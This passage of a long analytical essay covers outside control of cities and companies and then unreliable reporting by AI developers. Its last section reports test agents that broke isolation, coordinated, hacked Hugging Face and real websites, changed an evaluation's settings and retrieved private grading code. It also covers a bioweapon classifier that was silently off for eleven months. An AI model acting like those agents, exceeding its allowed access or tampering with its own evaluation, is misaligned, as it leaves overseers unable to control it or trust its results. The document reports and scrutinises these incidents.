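| Growth cap | Wells Fargo; Boeing's 737 MAX | Freedom to expand | One reliable measure of size or output, and whether the faults are fixed | The regulator lifts the cap, at once or in steps | Blocks good business too, and has little effect on a company that is not ready to grow |
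| Suspended applications | Ranbaxy | Approval of new products that rely on suspect data | Whether the original records support the data | The company proves its data or withdraws the applications | May leave existing products and other sites untouched |
| Compliance monitor | Settlements with the Justice Department | Privacy, and some control over its compliance programme | Whether the programme works in practice | Usually a fixed term | Effect seems to fade after the monitor leaves |

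## What gives an outside controller its authority, and what limits it?

A control board or monitor gets its power from a legislature, a judge, or the organisation it oversees, which may give up some of its own power to settle a case, borrow money or keep a licence. The source of the power determines how far the controller may go and who can overrule it.

### Where the power comes from

Statutes give the widest powers. A Supreme Court opinion in *Meriwether v. Garrett* (1880), which *Approaches to Municipal Takeover* cites as a root of modern takeovers, states that a legislature may enlarge, reduce or withdraw a city's powers "at its pleasure". Many state constitutions now promise cities some self-government, known as home rule, or forbid laws aimed at a single city, but these provisions rarely stop a takeover. Gillette (2014), in *Dictatorships for Democracy*, describes a challenge in Bridgeport,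 Connecticut, that failed because the judge thought the state's board existed only to help the city borrow and did not interfere with the city's daily operations. Judges also tend to defer to a board's financial expertise. But a state cannot by itself force a city's creditors to accept less than the city owes them.

A takeover law can be legally sound without the public's consent. Michigan voters rejected the state's emergency manager law in a November 2012 referendum. The next month, legislators passed a similar law and attached spending to it, because Michigan's constitution exempts spending laws from referendums.

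A court order gives narrower powers because it has to fit the violation that was proved or admitted. Under the federal rules, a judge must hear both sides before appointing an outsider to carry out such an order, and the company can object to the outsider's findings and appeal. After a federal judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, as monitor. Apple fought him almost from the start. In February 2014, an appeals court let him continue but ruled that he could check only whether Apple had suitable antitrust policies and taught them to its staff, not whether the staff were obeying the law. Facebook's privacy assessor similarly checked a programme and not the conduct it was meant to prevent.

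A company can agree in a settlement to more than a court would have ordered, and it then has little ground to object to terms it signed. But the company also negotiates those terms, and Boeing's case showed that a judge who finds them too weak can do little unless the deal includes a guilty plea.

An outside controller can also gain authority by providing money. In 1991, Massachusetts appointed a receiver to run the bankrupt city of Chelsea in place of its mayor. The city had asked for the takeover, and the state paid at least half of the city's budget while it recovered. *Democratic Dissolution* (Wilde-Anderson, 2012) treats this as the older and better model, in which a city gives up power in return for help. However, a city that can't pay its police can't realistically refuse. Lenders' conditions can also take effect without public debate. In Yonkers, New York, the state comptroller gained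 new powers over the city through promises to bondholders, without a vote in the legislature.

A licence works similarly, since the holder accepts conditions in return for permission to operate. American federal agencies must generally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or withdrawing it. They can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety requires it. The holder can also ask a court to strike out a condition that the agency had no authority to impose or cannot justify.

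### Can a takeover restore self-government?

The legal questions are fairly settled for American cities, but whether takeovers are compatible with democracy is much more contested. Gillette, a law professor at New York University who advised Detroit's emergency manager without pay, argues that they can be democratic and compares them to the dictatorships of the Roman Republic. In an emergency, a Roman dictator took nearly absolute power for at most six months, had to step down as soon as the task was finished, and could not permanently change the constitution. Romans considered this consistent with their republic because its purpose was to restore normal politics.

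Gillette argues that a city usually fails because its normal politics have stopped serving its residents. Council members trade favours for their own districts, well-organised groups get contracts and benefits, and nobody is responsible for the total cost. Residents who can afford to leave do so, and the rest pay more for worse services. Another election under the same rules won't help much. An outsider who doesn't need these groups' votes may give most residents more of what they want than their elected officials do.

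A city's finances also affect people outside it. If one city defaults, lenders may charge its neighbours more. If the state rescues it without conditions, other cities learn that they can overspend. The city's voters have little reason to care about either problem.

Gillette would go further than the Romans and let a board redesign the city's government, for example by strengthening the mayor. Residents could reverse the changes after the board left, usually by a simple majority, but they would have tried the new system first. Gillette and David Skeel, another law professor, have argued that bankruptcy courts can already order such changes. Skeel later joined Puerto Rico's board. He conceded in The Nation's *Meet the Legal Theorists Behind the Financial Takeover of Puerto Rico* that the process is not democratic, but said it could make a government more democratic and responsive.

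This is a serious argument. The usual reply, that boards are unelected, doesn't answer it, because a city council that has hidden its deficits for ten years has also deprived voters of a real choice.

### The case against

Wilde-Anderson's main objection is that the argument is wrong about the cause of the trouble. In Benton Harbor, Michigan, more than 48 percent of residents were poor, and the largest local employer was cutting thousands of jobs. The state's emergency manager could not change either fact. Under the 2011 law, the city council could only open its meetings, close them and approve the minutes. To collect unpaid rubbish fees, the manager combined them with the water bill, so people who did not pay for rubbish collection could lose their water.

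A manager in a hurry may also sell things the city will later need, or sell them cheaply. In Pontiac, the manager sold for $580,000 a disused stadium that had cost $55 million to build, and later went to work for the buyer. The manager said the city needed to escape the maintenance costs, which may well be true. But residents had no vote on the sale and no meeting where they could have blocked it. In Highland Park, a jury ordered a former manager to repay $264,000. Wilde-Anderson concludes that a takeover law should assume managers are as open to self-dealing as the officials they replace.

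Creditors often benefit from takeovers. In 2011, Rhode Island gave bondholders first claim on its cities' tax revenue, shortly before Central Falls, a small city run by a state receiver, went bankrupt. The bondholders lost nothing, while retired police officers and firefighters had their pensions cut severely. Gillette himself reports this case and accepts that boards may favour creditors over residents. He also notes that lenders had charged interest for the risk of default, so they had no strong claim to be protected from it.

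Race sharpens the dispute. The Thurgood Marshall Institute argues that states often neglect majority-Black cities for years before taking them over, and that takeovers promote the false idea that the cities' leaders are incompetent. Benton Harbor was 91 percent Black, while its prosperous neighbour across the river was 88 percent white.

There is only weak evidence that takeovers work much better than elected government. If they did, some residents might accept these drawbacks. Kobes (2009), in *Out of control?*, found that large cities under control boards usually recovered, but so did similar cities in crisis without them. Boards did worse in places with fewer than 25,000 people. LSE's *State appointed managers are no better than local officials* (2023) reports that emergency managers resolved financial crises no better than the officials they replaced. But *Decree or Democracy?* compared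 eight takeovers with similarly distressed local governments and found that managers improved budgetary solvency, which is roughly the ability to cover the year's costs. These findings can both be right if a manager can balance a budget without fixing the causes of the deficit.

Kobes also compared the 1990s boards in Miami and Washington. State and local leaders in Miami cooperated from the start, and the city's politicians came to support the reforms. Washington's board had much broader powers and faced constant controversy, which reduced its lasting effect. Too much power can therefore make a board less effective, because officials want to undo its work after it leaves.

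### Who could have stopped Flint's managers?

Flint, Michigan, had a series of state-appointed managers from 2011 to 2015. Schragger (2016), in *Flint and right of local self government*, cites the city's poisoned water to argue, contrary to Gillette, that replacing elected officials is bad policy as well as undemocratic.

In March 2013, Flint's elected council voted 7 to 1 to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron, which would eventually replace the water that the city bought from Detroit. The emergency managers decided, without a council vote, to use the Flint River while the pipeline was under construction. Detroit offered to keep supplying water in the meantime, but the emergency manager, Darnell Earley, declined in March 2014. The state's environmental regulator wrongly advised that corrosion treatment could wait.

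An early warning came in October 2014, when a General Motors engine plant stopped using the water because it was corroding metal parts. In March 2015, the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. Earley's successor, Jerry Ambrose, had the legal power to ignore the vote, and he did. He called it incomprehensible because of the cost, which he put at more than $12 million a year.

Michigan's law let a city remove a manager who had served for 18 months. Flint could not use this safeguard because the state changed managers so often that none of them served that long under the law. The state also kept control after the managers left. When it lent the city $7 million in April 2015, it made Flint promise not to return to Detroit's water without the state's permission. The city switched back that October.

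The governor could have dismissed the managers at any time, and state or federal regulators could have ordered the city to treat the water. But the governor appointed the head of the state's environmental regulator. So the managers and the people best placed to correct them answered to the same politician, who depended on votes from the whole state.

Elected officials might also have failed to prevent the disaster in Flint. Newark, New Jersey, had a lead crisis a few years later under an elected mayor and council. CityLab (2016) blamed Michigan's inflexibility for part of Flint's distress, but it also noted that some cities will need a state's help. Still, Flint's council tried to change course about seven months before the state did, and residents would have spent less time drinking the water if its vote had been binding. The case is therefore strong evidence against giving a controller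 the final say on health, but weaker evidence against outside control of a budget.

### Puerto Rico's board in the Supreme Court

Aurelius, an investment firm that held Puerto Rican debt, and other challengers argued that the appointments to Puerto Rico's board were invalid. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm important "Officers of the United States", and the Senate had confirmed none of the board's members. An appeals court agreed with the challengers, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

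In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the requirement does apply in Puerto Rico, but only to officers with primarily federal duties. Congress can create local offices in the territories and fill them in other ways. The justices found the board's duties primarily local because it wrote budgets for Puerto Rico, represented the island in bankruptcy and enforced its own demands for evidence in the island's courts. Puerto Rico also paid the board's expenses.

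The ruling protected years of work on the island's debt, but it treats the members as local officials although nobody in Puerto Rico's government helped to choose them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but doubted this part of the reasoning. In the early 1950s, Congress had recognised the island's right to govern itself under its own constitution, and she questioned whether Congress could now create local officers there without the islanders' consent. No party had raised the point, so the Court did not decide it.

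In the second case, the Center for Investigative Journalism, a Puerto Rican newsroom, sued the board for records that included its members' communications with officials. The newsroom had been requesting records since 2016, and it sued under the island's constitution, which gives a right of access to public records. According to Justia's *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Centro De Periodismo* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the board. Governments in the United States are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent or Congress clearly removes the immunity, and the Court found that the law creating the board did not clearly do so.

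In the public records case, the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that Puerto Rico's financial oversight board has immunity, but did not decide whether it does. López-Santana overstates this in *Puerto Rico and an Unfulfilled PROMESA*, writing that the courts have established the board's immunity. Mann (2023), in *Justices side with Puerto Rico’s financial oversight board in public records dispute*, considers the open question the most important thing about the case. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought that even Puerto Rico had no immunity in federal court.

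The two decisions leave residents with few ways to challenge the board. They have lost their best argument in federal court for making it open its files, and the law bars district courts from reviewing its decisions to certify plans and budgets. Vendrell Polanco (2025) sees a "profound democratic deficit" in how the United States governs its territories.

Residents did have one strong check on the board, because its plan to restructure the debt required new bonds that only the island's elected legislature could approve. The board wanted to cut pensions, at first by 25 percent and later by 8.5 percent for people receiving more than $1,500 a month. In *Lucha Si, Entrega No*, Velazquez describes how retirees and unions pressed legislators to hold out until the board agreed not to cut pensions at all. Velazquez argues that Congress should keep this shared power, because elected officials have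 to carry out the plan and will do it better if they have agreed to it. Creditors could reply that it gave one group a veto at everybody else's expense.

### When the controller takes over a company

Most of the democratic objection to outside control does not apply to companies. Only shareholders have a right to elect a bank's managers, and they bought their shares for profit and can usually sell them. But a company has legal protections that a city lacks. The Constitution forbids the government to take a company's property without due process, whereas a state may abolish a city without compensating it.

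Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government acts, but the hearing can come afterwards if delay would be dangerous. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed federal officials to seize a savings bank first and hear its objections later. The justices noted that banking had long been closely supervised, and that a public dispute beforehand might start a run. A regulator of another industry would need a similar reason to act before a hearing.

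Owners can lose a great deal under outside control without having a say. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and from 2012 it collected nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the law allowed the controller to put the public's interest ahead of the companies' own. Shareholders did keep some contractual rights, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $612 million for a breach of those rights. Anyone setting up outside control of a company should therefore state in advance whether the controller serves the owners, the creditors or the public, because these groups will disagree as soon as money is short.

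Trade secrets limit what a controller may publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's test data as property. Publishing the data could require compensation if the government had promised to keep them secret, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that the law allowed publication. A legislature that wants a controller to publish companies' documents should therefore authorize publication before the controller collects them.

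Employees who talk to a monitor also need protection, because the monitor isn't their lawyer and what they say may reach prosecutors or their boss. If they fear being fired for answering honestly, they will give safe answers and the monitor will learn little.

### Who watches the monitor?

Companies pay their monitors, so a monitor who hopes for work from other companies may go easy on this one, and one who bills by the hour may keep finding reasons to stay. Four lawyers who each bill $1,000 an hour for 30 hours a week cost $12 million over two 50-week years. Apple complained that its monitor, Bromwich, charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee, and that his first two weeks cost $138,432. The complaint was reasonable, although Apple would have disliked a less expensive monitor too.

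The choice of monitor has caused scandals. In 2007, Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, settled with several makers of artificial hips and knees. To monitor one of them, Zimmer, he picked a firm run by John Ashcroft, who had been his boss as attorney general. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. The Justice Department responded in 2008 with rules that require a committee to consider the candidates, check them for conflicts of interest and get approval from a senior official. Companies must also promise not to hire their monitor for a period afterwards, since the prospect of a later job can influence a monitor as a bribe would.

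Secrecy is harder to fix. In 2012, the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept a monitor after its weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. John Gleeson, the federal judge who approved the agreement, insisted on supervising it and obtained the monitor's report. Hubert Dean Moore, a customer with a complaint about his mortgage, asked for a copy, and in 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version. The bank and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that employees would stop speaking freely to monitors and that criminals would learn where the bank was vulnerable.

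An appeals court sided with them in 2017. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise such an agreement while it is in force, so the report was not a court document that the public could demand to see. The prosecutors dropped the charges that December, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the bank deserved this. In 2024, in a freedom of information case brought by the journalist Jason Leopold, a different appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider whether releasing parts of the report would do real harm.

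The arguments for secrecy are good reasons to remove names and descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses from a monitor's report, but not to withhold the monitor's conclusions. For example, telling a bank's customers that the bank had missed half of its deadlines would not help anyone launder money.

In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, issued a policy that made monitors rarer and cheaper. Under it, prosecutors should impose a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. They have to consider the risk of another serious offence, whether a regulator already oversees the company, how good its compliance programme is, and whether it can test its own controls. The policy also caps monitors' hourly rates and requires an approved budget and meetings between the monitor, the company and the prosecutors at least twice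 a year.

The policy's limits on fees are sensible, and the regular meetings let a company raise complaints before they become lawsuits. The emphasis on a company's ability to test itself is more worrying, because it suits a company that had one corrupt sales office but not one that lied in its own reports. The policy also did nothing to make monitors' reports public.

### Conditions that both sides accept

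Gillette and Wilde-Anderson both want outside control to begin only in a real financial emergency. Wilde-Anderson insists on strict, objective triggers because vague ones invite political and racial bias. Rhode Island's law, for example, allowed a takeover for a "fiscal emergency" without defining one. Gillette is less suspicious of states, but he admits that takeovers often seem to happen when the governor and the mayor belong to different parties, and that nobody has tested this properly.

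Wilde-Anderson and Gillette also want the controller to work in public and explain its decisions. Wilde-Anderson would keep the normal schedule of council meetings and have the manager report at them. Gillette thinks a takeover need not prevent public deliberation, and that a board with broad powers owes residents more explanation because its motives are open to doubt.

Wilde-Anderson and Gillette differ on how outside control should end. Wilde-Anderson wants the law to set an end point or require public reauthorisation. Gillette prefers to end control when the organisation passes a test, because a deadline can make a manager rush. Detroit's manager seems to have rushed as the date approached when the council could remove him. Gillette's test would measure services as well as budgets, using indicators such as crime rates and working streetlights. A legislature could combine the two approaches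 by having control lapse on a fixed date unless the controller publicly shows that the organisation still fails the test.

It is less clear that the sources agree on a right of appeal. Gillette expects judges to defer to boards, and Wilde-Anderson relies more on state audits and a selection committee that includes local officials. The Constitution largely settles the matter for companies, because an owner who loses property can demand a hearing. A city's appeal needs to go to someone who did not appoint the controller. In Flint, that person could have reviewed the council's March 2015 vote and asked Ambrose to justify his refusal to act on it.

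The remaining disagreement is about how much power a controller should have. Gillette would let a board rebuild a city's government, while Wilde-Anderson would limit a manager to financial matters, forbid the sale of public land and leave planning to elected officials. Narrower powers are safer for a controller whose judgement nobody has tested.

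## Which reports by AI developers have proved unreliable?

The clearest cases of false reporting in the AI business have involved small companies that made false claims about their revenue or how much work their AI did. At the leading developers, the known faults are mostly errors, omissions and flattering wording in reports on safety or performance. This difference may be partly because accountants have long experience in checking revenue, while few outsiders have had the access to check a safety test.

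The strength of the evidence varies too. A fault that a company admits is almost certainly real, though the company may have admitted only part of it. A finding by an outsider who saw the company's records is nearly as strong. An allegation by a prosecutor, a state or a campaign group may be true, but nobody has yet tested it against the accused's answer.

Anthropic accounts for a large share of the record, mainly because it publishes long reports on its own risks and has let outsiders check some of them. A developer that published nothing would have no known errors, so it would be unfair to rank the companies by counting them.

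### False revenue and false automation

Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025, a new chief executive took over and the company cut its past revenue figures. Bloomberg reported that it lowered the 2024 figure from $220 million to about $55 million, and the 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. A lender then seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company entered insolvency that May, blaming "historic challenges and past decisions".

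The restatement is in effect an admission that the figures were wrong, but it doesn't explain why. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts over several years. If two companies each bill the other $10 million, both can report $10 million more in sales, although neither is richer. VerSe denied the accusation. There is much weaker support for the more popular story that 700 Indian engineers had posed as Builder.ai's AI. Former engineers told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that they had been building ordinary software for clients.

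Nate, an American shopping app, promised to let people buy from any online shop with one tap while AI filled in the forms. Federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud in April 2025. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app rarely needed human help, when its true rate of automation was effectively zero. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger hid the real figure from most of his employees. If the allegations are true, investors could not have discovered the fraud by trying the app, because the goods arrived either way. They would have needed records showing whether a person or software had placed each order.

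The evidence is firmer against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its product removed the need for staff to take orders, but in January 2025 the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of them. Presto settled without admitting or denying this, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. As Kaplow and Shavell's theory would predict, a fine was of limited use against a company with so little left to lose.

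### Which accounts have auditors checked?

None of these three companies built frontier models. Two companies that do build them, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, are publicly traded and publish audited accounts every year, but the accounts cover each group as a whole. Alphabet combines the cost of developing its general AI models with other central costs, so a reader can't work out what its Gemini models cost to build.

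A private American company generally does not have to publish accounts. Outsiders long had to estimate OpenAI's finances from the accounts of Microsoft, which owned between a quarter and a third of the company. In the three months to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion, which suggests that OpenAI lost more than $9 billion.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed with the SEC for a share offering. The filing, called an S-1, must contain audited accounts, normally including three years of income statements for a company of this size. Investors who buy the shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in the filing without proving intent to deceive. For a company selling billions of dollars of shares, such lawsuits are a far larger threat than the $1 million maximum fine in SB 53.

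Audited accounts leave out much of what AI companies tell the public about their finances. Developers often announce "annualised" revenue, which usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company whose sales grew steadily over a year from almost nothing to $1 billion a month could announce $12 billion a year after earning little more than half of that. Auditors check the year's actual revenue, not the announced figure, and they do not test what a company says in its filing about the safety of its models.

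### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The best-documented dispute over a leading developer's safety report concerns one number in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published on August 14, covers the company's models up to July 15. It acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats a doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI doing AI research, as an early warning. The fear is that each generation of AI could speed up work on the next, in a loop. Anthropic also plans to have stronger precautions by the time it reaches this threshold, including ambitious security projects and logs of all its critical AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that the company was not close to having all of them. Anthropic therefore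 had something to gain from a figure just below 2.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

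In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate but misleading because it left out the uncertainty. Suppose a surveyor checking Tarn Line's ten-centimetre limit measures a crack at 9.85 centimetres with a ruler that could be off by two centimetres. "Not yet ten centimetres" would accurately report the measurement, but passengers would also want to know the margin of error. Anthropic's wording looks like selective disclosure, though the public evidence does not show why Anthropic chose it.

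### What METR found in October

METR published a second document the same day, assessing how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

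Part of the basis was a composite score from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa adds that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

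The evaluators also had internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The evaluators gave these polls little weight. People who write code faster may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

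These results can't prove that the August wording was wrong, because they concern a later date, when Anthropic had finished training newer models. The policy's threshold also counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, simple arithmetic gives a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. A different way of dividing the credit could give a result above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

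Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply in full. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He still thought Anthropic was right to redact the details because they were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for others.

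The reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method for going faster could add to the risk METR was measuring. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason. METR saw the redacted material and could say where a redaction mattered, so readers have much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, though outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic has therefore not conceded that it was wrong in August, when it said it had not yet met the threshold.

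### An earlier mistake in a small survey

METR had already found faults in Anthropic's previous report, from February, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to METR, Anthropic based this argument largely on a survey of 16 employees. With so few people, each answer counted for 6 percentage points, and Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no".

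The miscount was probably an honest error, and Anthropic was expected to revise the report. Its choice of the survey as evidence is harder to excuse. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work.

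METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record after release supported it. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. An outside body that checked only whether the final rating was correct would have passed this report without learning whether to trust the next one.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic itself disclosed a more serious omission in its August report. Its models run with classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, but these had not worked on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The fault affected 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). It lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards,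 until April 2026.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and alert logging. Nobody noticed for so long because the monitoring systems received no alerts, which looks much the same as a quiet week. If the filter had stopped blocking but kept logging, it would have recorded many alerts.

About 50,000 contractors, hired and vetted by outside suppliers, had access to the platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic admitted many of these suppliers could not have screened out even an unsophisticated bad actor. After finding the fault, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search all the affected exchanges for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a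 sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though the purpose of a handful of conversations could have been either harmless or harmful.

That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out the dangerous exchanges, because people read fewer than a hundred of the 133 million.

Anthropic published the February report while the safeguard was off. The report did not treat the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic has since changed its February rating for this kind of biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change quiet, although the company announced the fault and conceded that other problems it doesn't know about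 are now more likely.

The same report describes how Anthropic tried to find omissions by having its model Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. The model had access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Its review called the section honest and found no claim that the writers seemed to know was false. But it described one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported, and noted that the section left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

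A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but it had access that some human reviewers lacked. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments, but they have little chance of finding an incident that the company left out.

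### Late reports at xAI and Google

Some developers have released models before reporting on their safety. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information. Outside testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. xAI published a short report in August, about six weeks after the release.

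Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to report publicly on its models' risks. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had described the early version as experimental. Neither side disputes the dates, so whether Google broke its promise depends on whether an experimental version open to the public counts as a release. I expect most users would think it does.

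A late report is less harmful than a false one, but it can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the first weeks after its release. The delay also lets the company see which problems outsiders find before it puts its own claims in writing.

### Choosing the version to test

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a special version "optimized for conversationality", as it disclosed in small print. The public version later ranked around 32nd. LMArena measures performance rather than safety, but a developer could also submit a special version for a safety test.

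LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on the test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions for different tests. This is close to an admission, though LeCun no longer spoke for Meta.

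*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than they deserved by chance, so a company that publishes only the best score publishes an inflated one. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

### Disputes over what a company promised

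OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 and treated it as the first of its models to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with this level of risk. The Midas Project, a campaign group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had broken California's SB 53 by not following its own framework.

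OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that had both high cyber ability and the ability to act independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

This is a critic's allegation, not a finding by the state. OpenAI may be reading the framework as its staff intended. But a company that writes its own rules unclearly should not get the benefit of the doubt. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer for the same reason. OpenAI could have clarified the framework before the release, and would then have had to publish and justify the change.

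Anthropic faced a similar complaint in May 2025. In 2023, it had promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level precautions without the detailed definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The summary of changes on its website did not mention that the promise had been dropped. A marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did disclose this, but few people would look there.

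Its August 2026 report also came with a narrower threshold for biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that would significantly help an attacker, and now covers those that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz found this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. A developer can accurately report that it has not crossed a threshold it recently moved, so readers need the old wording as well as the new result.

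### What OpenAI and Anthropic knew about their own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It also disclosed that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved its private grading code.

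California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Judging OpenAI's reports requires knowing when its staff first had signs that the agents were not isolated, and what the company was telling the public about its safeguards at the time. The company's assurances were false if it kept giving them after employees knew, and careless if nobody had looked. The lawsuit may produce internal messages that show whether employees knew.

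The incident also prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. Mowshowitz writes that the company found an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed any of this at the time.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, has criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, according to Calvin's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the list at length and disputed parts of it. The letter was plainly right about the misconfiguration, because a correctly configured test would have had no connection to the internet. Its claim about the models' goals depended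 on why they had used the connection, which is much harder to know.

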